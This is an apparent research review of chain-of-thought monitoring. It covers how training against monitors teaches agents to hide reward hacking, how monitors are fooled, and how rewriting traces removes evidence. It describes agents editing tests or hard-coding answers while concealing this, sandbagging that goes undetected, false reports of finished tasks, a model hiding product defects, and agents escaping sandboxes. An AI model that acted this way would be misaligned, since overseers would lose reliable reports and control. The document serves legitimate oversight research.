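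Suppose the coding agent makes 16 attempts at the function that counts days. In eight it hard-codes 366 and says so, in two it hard-codes 366 silently, in two it works out the leap-year rule, and in four it fails the test. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, all 12 passing attempts have an advantage of 0.58, so open hard-coding becomes more common. If an attempt instead earns the reward only when it passes the test and a monitor flags nothing in its reasoning, the eight open shortcuts have an advantage of −0.58. The two honest solutions and the two silent shortcuts each have an advantage of 1.73, so the update favours them equally.

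The updated model makes the next attempts and uses the same weights to reason on every other task. It may therefore leave out such admissions later, even when no monitor is present and no scaffold has rejected anything.

A retry loop with the same test and monitor would accept the same four attempts. However long it ran, it would release honest solutions and silent shortcuts in the same ratio as the agent writes them, which here is one to one. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning can change this ratio, depending on which behaviour is easier to learn and earns more reward.

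### Penalising stated intent

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first used a monitor only to observe training. As a frontier reasoning model trained on coding tasks, GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its runs. The frontier model found two shortcuts that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing framework skip tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of the uses of these shortcuts when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

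Baker and colleagues then trained a smaller agent with the monitor as part of the reward. Each task was a small codebase with some failing tests, and the agent earned a reward if it made all of them pass. The prompt prohibited editing the tests or the testing framework, but the agent could still do so. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits to the tests. This misses other shortcuts, such as hard-coding, but they found by inspection that editing tests was the easiest one for the agent to learn.

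Without a penalty, the agent cheated increasingly often as training went on, and did so openly in its reasoning. Halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that saw only the reasoning caught almost every case. In a second run, the agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and this monitor raised no flag. That agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the agent considered a few strategies and named files it wanted to look at, then edited a test to always pass.

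The penalty therefore changed the agent's stated reasoning far more than its behaviour. A developer with only the monitor's reports would have seen reported misbehaviour fall to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues knew the cheating continued because they had built tasks in which a program could detect it, and they note that developers often have no such measure.

Baker and colleagues also compared this training with regeneration, in which each agent sampled up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. The agent trained with the penalty almost always passed, so the filter had little effect on it. By the middle of training, the agent trained without the penalty often had all 32 attempts rejected because it kept writing that it would cheat.

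Early in training, even after filtering, the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the other agent, and its accepted solutions were no more likely to involve cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while it stayed low for the other agent. The filter relied on the agent revealing its cheating in its reasoning, and the penalty had trained it not to. On many tasks the filter rejected all 32 attempts and returned nothing, though a developer could take this as a sign that the agent had learned to cheat.

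This is the most direct evidence on how the two approaches compare, but it comes from one agent and one kind of shortcut. The monitor had no access to the agent's actions. With access, it would probably have detected the edits to the tests. Editing a test also takes little reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect more complex shortcuts to be harder to hide, because agents may have to reason through them in writing, but they also expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve.

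### When the two rewards conflict

Other researchers trained models against a check on their reasoning and found that the traces stayed informative. An account from 2026 tries to predict which outcome will occur. It splits the reward into a part that depends only on the output, such as passing tests, and a part that depends only on the reasoning text, such as avoiding a monitor's flag. The output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work the task requires. The reasoning reward shapes only the words. The account assumes that models start out transparent, with the critical steps of a hard problem in their text, and distinguishes three cases:

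- The rewards are **in conflict** if text that earns the reasoning reward can't describe the computation that earns the output reward. An agent that has to cheat to pass the tests, and loses reward for mentioning it, is in this position.
- They are **orthogonal** if some text can earn the reasoning reward and also describe the computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since the agent can announce its plan to cheat in capitals.
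- They are **aligned** if earning the reasoning reward also pushes the model towards a better output, as a penalty for faulty steps in a derivation can.

The researchers tested the account on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor into code, and in the other it tracked the state of a coin through a series of flips. They paired each task with several reasoning rewards and classified the pairs in advance. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds. In the coin task, a length penalty alone created a conflict because it led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with certainty. The models also had much more difficulty satisfying conflicting rewards, which suggests that it takes considerable pressure to make them stop reasoning transparently.

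Whether a penalty conflicts with the output reward can depend on the task. If the coding agent can work out the leap-year rule, it can satisfy both the test and the monitor with honest reasoning. If the test is wrong and only a shortcut can pass it, the agent can satisfy both only by leaving the shortcut out of its trace. A mix of such tasks could explain why the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment produced both more genuine solutions and more concealment, although they didn't sort their tasks this way.

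Part of this account applies to scaffolds. A developer can ask whether an accurate description of the agent's work could pass a given check. It would pass a formatting check, and it would often pass VeriCoT's logic check if the model reached its answer by valid steps. But if the agent has hard-coded something, an accurate description would fail a check that rejects any mention of hard-coding.

The answer matters most for after-the-fact rewriting, because a rewriter can't escape the conflict by changing the action, as an agent in training sometimes does. If the code returns a fixed 366 and the check rejects any trace that says so, every trace that passes must leave that fact out or misstate it. A separate rewriter also has an easier job than the models in these experiments, because it doesn't have to solve the task with the words it writes. The difficulty that slows a model's training under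 conflicting rewards may therefore not slow the rewriter at all.

The tests most relevant to repair loops used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model's weights stay fixed and it learns from earlier attempts and their rewards in its prompt. The same classification predicted the results of these tests. This supports the earlier concern that a model may respond to a checker's feedback by leaving out the flagged sentence.

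### Concealment without a monitor

This account starts from a model whose reasoning carries the computation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, whose theorems came up earlier, also reports experiments in which the text had less work to do. Small Qwen models with 7 billion parameters trained on three kinds of task, each with a deliberate flaw in its reward:

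- In MBPP, the agent wrote short Python functions and saw two of the three tests. It could earn the full reward by hard-coding the answers to those two.
- In BigMath, it answered hard mathematics questions, and the program accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- In Lean4, it translated mathematical statements into a formal language, and the reward required only that the result compile. A statement that says nothing beyond "true" compiles.

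On BigMath and Lean4, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward ignored the reasoning completely, so there was no reasoning reward for the output reward to conflict with. The agent wrote what looked like a real attempt, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. This was probably because answering with a negative number takes no working out, so the reasoning didn't have to lead to the answer.

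Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. On MBPP, the agent hard-coded less for about the first 400 training steps, then went back to hard-coding once it had learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted. The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the experiments show that training can produce justifications that mislead a small monitor, but not how a stronger one would have done. GPT-4o, the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment, failed in much the same way, though it too could read only the reasoning.

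The deceptive traces were easy to read. A GPT-5.4-mini judge scored the final models' traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how completely the reasoning accounts for the answer. Legibility was at least 3.94 in every condition, but coverage on MBPP was only 0.81 after training on the task reward alone.

Coverage scores can also mislead. On BigMath, adding the monitor's reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27, while the monitor's accuracy fell further. A judge can find a long, plausible derivation complete even if the final answer has little to do with it. Anyone who used such a judge to certify rewritten traces would face the same problem.

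### A reward for informative reasoning

The researchers then added a reward for traces that help predict their own outputs. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 traces and outputs. Let π(o|z,x) be the probability that the model gives output o after trace z. The estimated information for one attempt is

Î = log π(o|z,x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(o|zₖ,x)],

where the sum covers all 16 traces. An output earns a high reward if its own trace makes it much more likely than a typical trace for the same prompt does. The researchers divide this figure by the length of the output and put a limit on the reward.

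Suppose code with a fixed 366 has an average probability of 0.2 across the 16 traces. After a trace containing "I will hard-code 366", the probability rises to 0.8, and the estimate is log 4, or 1.39 nats. After one containing "I will make sure leap years work", it falls to 0.1, and the estimate is −0.69 nats. The agent now loses reward when its reasoning makes the code it writes less likely. No one has to label the shortcut or tell the agent what to disclose.

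When this term was added to the task and monitor rewards, the agent unlearned hard-coding on MBPP and never started giving negative answers on BigMath. On Lean4 it still took shortcuts, but less often. On MBPP and BigMath, the monitor was about as accurate as under a reward based on the true labels, which a developer would rarely have. Coverage rose to 2.60 on MBPP and from about 1 to 2.47 on Lean4. So training against a monitor doesn't have to make the trace uninformative if another reward ties the trace to the output.

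A model could try to collect this reward by copying its answer into the reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1% and the average estimate from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers conclude that current models don't seem to exploit it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model may repeat its answer to get the reward without saying why.

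### Restoring evidence after training has removed it

Some of the same researchers asked whether later training can reverse the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took models whose reasoning had already become uninformative and trained them further on a version of the information reward, with no task reward and no monitor. This version concentrates on the least informative traces and limits how far the output that follows a given trace can change from what it was before. Without that limit, the agent could learn to use "I will make sure leap years work" as a private signal for hard-coding. Its traces would then be informative in the mathematical sense but useless to a reader.

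One of these models had learned to hard-code on MBPP while evading a monitor. The table shows its behaviour before and after further training, along with two comparisons, one in which the researchers rewarded longer traces and one in which they used the information reward without the limit.

| Further training | Runs that pass by a shortcut | Correct solutions | Shortcuts the monitor catches | False alarms |
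|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The share of all runs that contained a shortcut the monitor missed fell from about 85% before the extra training to about 17% after it. Longer traces alone barely improved detection, even though they matched the average length of the traces in the last row.

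A run that used to contain a silent shortcut can change in two ways. The agent may take the same shortcut and say so, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it may reason differently and write different code, which they call replacement. They found mostly replacement on MBPP. When they combined traces from one version of the model with code written by the other, the traces accounted for most of the improvement. The model from before the extra training already wrote correct code when given the new traces, but it had rarely produced such traces itself. It often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the tests. After the extra training, the description matched the program more often.

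Anwar and colleagues reproduced a customer-support model, based on GPT-OSS-120B, that earlier researchers had trained to hide product defects using only invented documents. The documents described a monitor that reads reasoning and a threat of shutdown if it found any sign of concealment. They contained no examples of evasive reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the model's own traces. The model still denied defects in 55.6% of the runs in which a product had one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Further training cut denials to 24.5% and raised the monitor's detection rate to 93.1%.

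In the mildest case, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and its combined score for coverage and legibility on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Later training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, so short traces can be more informative than those produced by a simple length penalty.

These results weaken the case that the damage is permanent, but retraining an evasive agent will only make its later traces more informative. The earlier traces still lack whatever the agent left out. Nearly two thirds of the remaining shortcuts on MBPP also went undetected. Anwar and colleagues say further work has to establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

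### What ordinary training does

OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 evaluations, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not score the reasoning, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) says that monitorability can emerge from training on problems with checkable answers, even when it is not rewarded.

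The BigMath and Lean4 tasks, whose results seem to contradict this, offered a shortcut that needed no reasoning, and the BigMath prompt included a hint about it. On a hard problem with a sound check, the model earns its reward by reasoning well, and useful reasoning is also informative. Developers can't assume that all their training tasks are like this, because the frontier model that Baker and colleagues monitored found exploitable flaws in nearly every environment.

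OpenAI has also applied direct pressure to reasoning by accidentally grading the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. This violated its own policy. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about the incident. The review also mentions a similar accident at Anthropic that affected 8% of training episodes.

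The incident limits what anyone can conclude from the 2025 experiment. Penalizing admissions of cheating can nearly eliminate them in an environment built to invite cheating, but weaker or less focused pressure may have no effect that current tests can detect. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would degrade the reasoning, and it kept its policy of not grading reasoning.

Researchers also measure controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by ending every trace with a given phrase. A model that can't follow such instructions would probably struggle to hide a plan from a monitor, so low controllability is reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability fell with additional post-training. But its November study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it. OpenAI concluded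 that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable, based on this finding and on models' improving ability to reason without a written trace.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model and the training data, but they show that more of it doesn't consistently make reasoning easier or harder to control. OpenAI also describes both properties in its November study as imperfect proxies. A model may be able to shape its reasoning but have no tendency to do so. Even a model that can't follow instructions about its reasoning may learn to leave things out if training rewards it for doing so.

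### Training compared with rewriting at run time

Baker and colleagues' experiments with agents show that the same monitor can have different effects depending on whether it filters attempts or supplies a reward. The table also compares repair and after-the-fact rewriting.

| | Training on acceptable reasoning | Regeneration | Repair | After-the-fact rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's weights change? | Yes | No | No | No |
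| Can the answer change? | Yes, on later tasks too | Yes | Yes, after the point of repair | No |
| Does the effect persist and accumulate? | Yes, with every update | No, if attempts are independent | Within a run, while the edits and feedback stay in the prompt | Only if the agent goes on to read the rewritten text |
| Can a developer recover the original trace? | No, since the trained model never writes it | Yes, if the scaffold stores rejected attempts | Yes, if the scaffold stores the text before the edit | Yes, if the scaffold stores it |
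| Does the model have an incentive to adapt to the check? | Yes, because evasion can earn the reward | No, if attempts are independent | Yes, if the feedback shows what the check rejects | Not the agent, but the rewriter has to satisfy the check |

The most important practical difference between rewriting a trace and training a model to produce an acceptable one is that rewriting starts from an original that can be kept. A scaffold can store it in a few kilobytes, and a developer who later suspects a shortcut can read it. A trained model produces the acceptable trace directly, so there is no earlier version to read. Running an older version of the model on the same task would show how that model reasons, but not what the newer one left out.

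Over a long run, a repair loop can resemble training. If the agent's history shows that the checker has flagged its wording ten times, the agent may avoid those words in the next step, much as a trained model would. The effect ends when the scaffold starts a new run with an empty history, unless the scaffold saves lessons from one run for the next.

### When accepted traces become training data

Developers often fine-tune models on model-written reasoning, and they may naturally keep only the traces that passed a scaffold's check. Fine-tuning on those traces trains the model to produce reasoning that passes the check, even if developers never reward the model for its reasoning.

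In the earlier invented example, the agent took 100 shortcuts and admitted 80 of them. A rewriter then deleted 70 of the admissions, so the final traces showed 10 shortcuts and hid 90. A model that learned to imitate these runs exactly would take as many shortcuts as the original agent but admit only a tenth of them. It would leave out the other admissions when it first wrote its traces, so no earlier version would contain them.

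Regeneration would supply better data, because only about 32 in 1,000 accepted runs contain a shortcut. But only 11 of those 32 include an admission, and repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains a new model on the accepted runs and puts it through the same loop, and the checker again rejects seven of every eight admissions. About 23 in 1,000 runs accepted in this second round contain a shortcut, and fewer than 2 of those 23 include an admission. The share of shortcuts that are admitted falls from 80% before the first round to 33% after it and 6% after the second.

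The retry count also becomes less useful. The checker rejected 7% of the original agent's attempts but rejects only about 1% of the new model's, so a developer watching the rejection rate would see a steady improvement. Some of the drop is real improvement, because shortcuts have become rarer, but the rest comes from the model learning to pass the checker. Baker and colleagues' penalised agent did the same, and the filter hardly ever rejected it.

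Real fine-tuning doesn't copy its data this exactly. No experiment described here compared how well a monitor did with a model trained on original traces and with one trained on versions rewritten to pass a check. *MiraMind* came closest, finding that a model contradicted itself less after training on rewritten traces, but it didn't test a monitor.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn a way of reasoning from examples and apply it more widely. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fine-tuned open-weight reasoning models on traces that followed instructions about how to reason. In early results, the models became meaningfully better at following such instructions on a separate set of evaluations. The examples taught the models to control their reasoning, not to conceal anything, but concealment requires some of that control.

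This kind of fine-tuning often comes before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues warn that the example traces could teach a model less monitorable reasoning, which later rewards could then strengthen. In the 16 attempts above, the update could favour silent shortcuts only because the agent had already produced two of them. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up traces would make the agent produce more of them before reinforcement learning began.

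Published accounts of how developers train open-weight models show where this could happen. One model's training begins with a "cold start", in which it learns from examples of long reasoning, and continues with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer gives few details about the examples, and it is unclear how much direct pressure, if any, the training put on the reasoning. Some developers also train models for agent tasks separately from mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Training may therefore have selected for different reasoning when a model edits code than when it solves a mathematics problem, so a test of monitorability on one task may not predict monitorability on the other.

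## What monitors detect with and without the original reasoning

Researchers have measured how well monitors perform with and without the original reasoning. The difference roughly estimates how much worse a monitor performs when the released trace contains no useful information. Nobody has yet compared monitors on the same runs before and after the traces were rewritten to pass a check.

### How OpenAI scores a monitor

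OpenAI's suite from December 2025 has 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments, which are separate sets of tasks. To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what really happened in each run. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three types of evaluation, each with its own way of finding out:

- **Intervention evaluations** (six of the 13) change one thing in the prompt or environment and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. In one, a model diagnoses a patient from a case file, and some prompts include the patient's own opinion, which is correct. If the model gives that diagnosis more often when it sees the opinion, the opinion influenced some of its answers, and the monitor should find signs of this.
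- **Process evaluations** (two) use mathematics and physics problems that have hard-to-guess answers and only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. The experts listed three routes to the answer. A model that gets it right almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor should find that route in the trace.
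- **Outcome-property evaluations** (five) look for behaviour that the researchers can establish from the actions or output. In one, the coding tasks are impossible, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of faulty runs it flags by the share of sound runs it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

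The earlier invented example shows why OpenAI didn't use plain accuracy. An ideal monitor of the original traces catches 80 of the 100 shortcuts with no false alarms, so it scores 0.80. After regeneration, only a third of the remaining shortcuts are visible and the score falls to 0.33, but the monitor's accuracy is still about 98% because shortcuts have become rare. After rewriting, the score is 0.10 and the accuracy is 91%.

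For intervention evaluations, OpenAI calculates the minimum share of answers that the intervention must have caused, and gives a monitor full marks for detection if it reports the influence at least that often. In the earlier example with a hint, that share was 60%. A monitor that reported the hint's influence in 70% of the hinted answers would get full marks, even if a rewrite then cut its reports to 60%. But under Fu and colleagues' bounds, the share of hint-caused answers it is certain to catch would fall from 50% to 33%. The score can therefore stay the same despite a moderate loss of evidence.

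Chance can also distort these scores. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that when an intervention has no real effect, random variation still makes it look effective on many problems. The monitor then gets a lower score for missing an influence that never existed. This had produced a false drop in monitorability late in one training run, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. The researchers now use 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the intervention had an effect, and the rest to score the monitor. A study of rewritten traces would need the same precaution. A rewrite can't remove evidence of an influence that wasn't there, so including such problems would make rewriting look less harmful to monitoring than it is.

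### Reasoning only, actions only, and everything

OpenAI tested its monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, with three views of a run. The reasoning-only monitor received the chain of thought but no tool calls, tool results or final answer. The action-only monitor received the tool calls, tool results and final answer but no chain of thought. The third monitor received everything, which is the setup OpenAI generally uses in practice.

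Averaged over the suite, the action-only monitor had middling scores. The reasoning-only monitor did much better at every level of reasoning effort. The monitor with access to everything generally did best. OpenAI reports that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and outputs in almost every setting.

There were exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions and answers, but the hardest of the tested models to monitor from its reasoning. Monitors were also very poor at detecting when a model had sided with the user in judging a personal dispute. In another environment, the tools were broken and some agents falsely reported finishing the task. Monitors missed some of these lies, probably because telling one takes no reasoning.

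The gap between monitors that see everything and monitors that see only actions estimates what the reasoning adds, but it depends heavily on the choice of tests. A final answer to a physics problem rarely shows which theorem the model used, so an action-only monitor has little chance in the process evaluations. The gap on coding tasks, such as the one Baker and colleagues measured, is more relevant to a developer who cares only about sabotage in code.

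The action-only score isn't a lower limit either, because misleading text can be worse than none. While training its frontier models, OpenAI found a few cases where an agent's final response fooled a monitor with text that seemed designed to fool a reward model. A rewritten trace could have the same effect, as could the justifications some models learn to write during training. *A False Average* found that changing only an agent's reasoning text sharply lowered detection of faults that the agent's actions alone did not reveal.

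An average over all the evaluations can hide a loss of monitorability in a few of them. When OpenAI trained a small model with a penalty for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking, monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations. OpenAI suspects the effect was small because the topics rarely came up in training. A checker that rejects only admissions of hard-coding would probably cause a similarly narrow loss, which a developer would notice only by looking at the coding results separately.

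These measurements come from models that are more than a year old. OpenAI also used only its own models as monitors, and these may have been better at reading other OpenAI models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in newer models, some faster than they expected. The original reasoning may therefore help monitors less today than it did in 2025.

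Monitoring a model's reasoning can still matter in a real incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI reached this conclusion in hindsight, and it doesn't establish whether monitoring the agents' actions alone would have raised the alarm as early.

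### Reasoning written where a reader can see it

Some developers don't expose a model's internal chain of thought. Researchers and customers can instead ask the model to reason step by step in its response and use that text as a substitute. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) compared the two kinds of text in six reasoning models, some open-source and some proprietary.

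The two kinds of text repeatedly differed in how much the model discussed writing its response, talked to itself, checked its work, explored and backtracked, and signposted its structure. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart with more than 90% accuracy. But classifiers trained on other models' text worked poorly on Claude models, so the pattern wasn't universal. The gap was wider on harder questions and when reasoning changed the final answer, which are the cases where a reader can learn most from the text.

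These models' visible reasoning disclosed less than their internal reasoning, as well as differing in style, which alone may not matter to a monitor. In one test, models that knew they were monitored tried to underperform on purpose without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output, compared with 8% when it reasoned internally. The paper attributes the difference to models selectively leaving their intentions out of the visible text. Monitors were also markedly worse at detecting a hint's influence when they read visible reasoning.

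Visible reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for internal reasoning in both research and oversight. A researcher who studied only the visible text would underestimate how much the internal reasoning reveals, and a developer whose monitor read only that text would miss more misconduct.

OpenAI found a similar contrast when it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, with their original reasoning still in context. Monitors improved more when they read the chain of thought that the model wrote before replying than when they read only the reply. This also fits OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models had trouble controlling their chains of thought on request. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of OpenAI's evaluations on 12 models and found that the relationship between this control and monitorability varied with the kind of instruction and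 the kind of evaluation.

A released trace, like visible reasoning, is meant to be read. PART and *MiraMind* change several of the features that distinguish the two kinds of text, including self-talk and backtracking.

The 2026 comparison can't show how much less a monitor would detect after a rewrite. Visible reasoning comes before the answer and can shape it, but a rewrite made afterward can't. The motives also differ. The models in the comparison left out their intentions because they knew they were being monitored, whereas a rewriter may only be trying to improve the prose or satisfy a checker.

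### What a monitor does with a passing result

A monitor of released traces may also know that each trace has passed a check. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how a related assurance affects monitors by giving them the correct answer to a problem.

Three frontier models answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 traces. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the traces, and two language models annotated and debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing where each label came from. In the final labels, 130 traces were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step. Eight other language models served as monitors and had to find the first false step, if there was one.

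Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty traces that a monitor flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 when they saw it as an unverified suggestion, and 0.796 when the prompt described it as known to be correct.

When given the certified answer, the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with a wrong answer. They could do this by comparing the trace's answer with the certified one, without checking the argument. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, they flagged 8 points fewer, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct answer can follow from a false step. With so few traces, the true change could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so there is no evidence of improvement.

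A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong answer would have scored 0.888, better than the average monitor, while catching none of the 24 errors. Most of these errors did little harm because the model repaired them, made them in a side remark, or reached an answer that didn't depend on them. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because an amplitude decreases. Amplitude was the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the frequency also falls.

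Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 unchanged traces with a wrong answer and presented that answer to seven of the monitors as certified correct. The monitors flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had already found the exact false step without help. It still passed the trace in 55% of those cases when given the wrong answer as certified, compared with 1% when given the true one.

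Strong monitors were also vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty traces when they came without an answer, but 19% when they came with the false certificate. Attaching a wrong certified answer to sound traces raised the monitors' flag rate by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step inside the derivation rather than the conclusion.

Telling a monitor that a trace has passed a check probably creates a similar temptation to giving it an answer key, though Yeadon and colleagues didn't test this. A logic solver's acceptance of an argument is some reason to expect fewer logical errors, but not fewer hidden shortcuts, because the solver doesn't check for them. If the check rejects admissions of faults, the faults that remain in accepted traces are also the harder ones to see.

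When a scaffold releases only traces that pass the check, every released trace has the notice, so it can't help a monitor tell a good trace from a bad one. It can only make the monitor more or less suspicious of all of them.

A monitor should therefore judge the trace before it learns the result of the check, and the scaffold should keep that first judgement. Letting the monitor revise it after seeing the result would bring back part of the problem. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on traces with a correct answer and a false step. Monitors shown the certified answer after a first verdict withdrew correct flags 19 percentage points more often than monitors only asked to reconsider.

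A developer can easily test whether a monitor's verdict depends on the check's reported result by giving it the same trace with a notice that the trace passed, with a notice that it failed, and with no notice. If the verdict changes, the monitor isn't judging the reasoning alone.

### What a released trace can leave out

Other evidence can replace some of what a released trace omits. The table separates the accepted attempt's actions and outputs from the scaffold's logs, which here record the calls, commands and verdicts from all attempts but no reasoning text. If the logs also stored the original traces, they would contain everything in the first column that the model had put into words.

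| What the trace can omit | Can actions and outputs supply it? | Can logs supply it? | Can tests or new runs supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Only if the action has no innocent explanation | Partly, for instance if the agent opened the test file just before writing 366 | No, a test can show that the code is wrong but not why |
| Abandoned approaches | Only if the agent left files behind | Those it tried, but not those it only considered | New runs may produce them again |
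| Doubt | Weakly, if the agent ran extra checks | Weakly, for the same reason | New runs can show how often the answer changes, but not which step was in doubt |
| Failed attempts and their number | No | Yes, if the scaffold records every attempt | New runs can estimate how often attempts fail |
| Mismatch between plan and action | No, because the original plan is missing | No, for the same reason | A test can compare the code with the released plan, but not with the original one |

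The number of failed attempts is the easiest of these to keep, since it only requires recording one figure per run. Evidence of intent is much harder to replace. In OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, a passing test proves that the model subverted the test, but not that it understood what it was doing. This matters to developers because a model that misread the task needs a different fix from one that decided to cheat.

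The model's internal activations may supply some of the information missing from a rewritten trace. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for patterns in those activations, as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by a language-model reviewer and an investigating agent. Probes don't depend on the wording of a trace, so rewriting it after the run can't affect them. But someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, while a plain admission in the original trace can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

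Rewriting a trace can hide a mismatch between plan and action, even when the goal is accuracy. Before Anwar and colleagues retrained it, one model described a general solution but hard-coded the tests. A monitor with both the original trace and the program could detect that contradiction. If a rewriter reads the program and corrects the trace to say that the program returns stored values, the new trace describes the program better but hides that the agent had described something else. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats such mismatches as a separate kind of failure, which its scores for readable and complete reasoning don't measure.

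Follow-up questions might also recover some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's results on this are preliminary, and the models could still read their original reasoning when they answered. If a scaffold has replaced that reasoning with a cleaner version in the model's context, the model has to answer from the cleaner version unless the scaffold restores the original trace before asking.

### When a clearer trace helps

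A rewrite can still help a limited monitor by making evidence easier to find, as in the earlier example of admissions buried in long traces. In a real trace from OpenAI's process evaluations, a model seemed to use the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about dividing whole numbers, but its reasoning was confusing and never named the theorem. A rewriter that recognised and named the theorem would make the trace easier to monitor.

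Some omissions are harmless. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the computation. A rewriter could safely delete many such steps, but not the agent's decision to return a fixed 366, because a monitor can't supply that from general knowledge.

This defence of rewriting is strongest when the information is present but hard to read. In OpenAI's outcome-property evaluations, missing information seems to have been the more common problem. Monitors that read the reasoning caught most of the misbehaviour. Outside the environment with broken tools, the researchers found no misses they could clearly attribute to the monitor or the trace, and most apparent misses came from ambiguous labels. In the environment with broken tools, some traces did not contain the evidence, so making them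 easier to read would not have helped.

Weaker monitors may have more trouble reading a trace, but a developer can also improve the monitor. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better and that reasoning monitors improved with more reasoning effort. The extra effort helped more when they could see the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. Improving the monitor in these ways takes more computing time, but it doesn't remove anything from the trace.

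Algaba and others (2026), cited by Yeadon and colleagues, found that how much summaries and full traces helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct depended substantially on the reader's ability and on whether it could see the prompt. A summary that helps a small monitor that can't see the prompt may add little for a stronger one that can.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores legibility and coverage separately. A rewriter can easily improve legibility, but it can improve coverage only if it has another source for what the original left out. A developer who measured only legibility would count the loss of an awkward admission as an improvement.

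The before-and-after test described earlier could measure both effects if the same monitor also read the two versions together. If the monitor did better with the rewrite than with the original, the rewrite made some evidence easier to find. If it did even better with both, the original contained evidence missing from the rewrite, so the developer would have a reason to give the monitor both versions.

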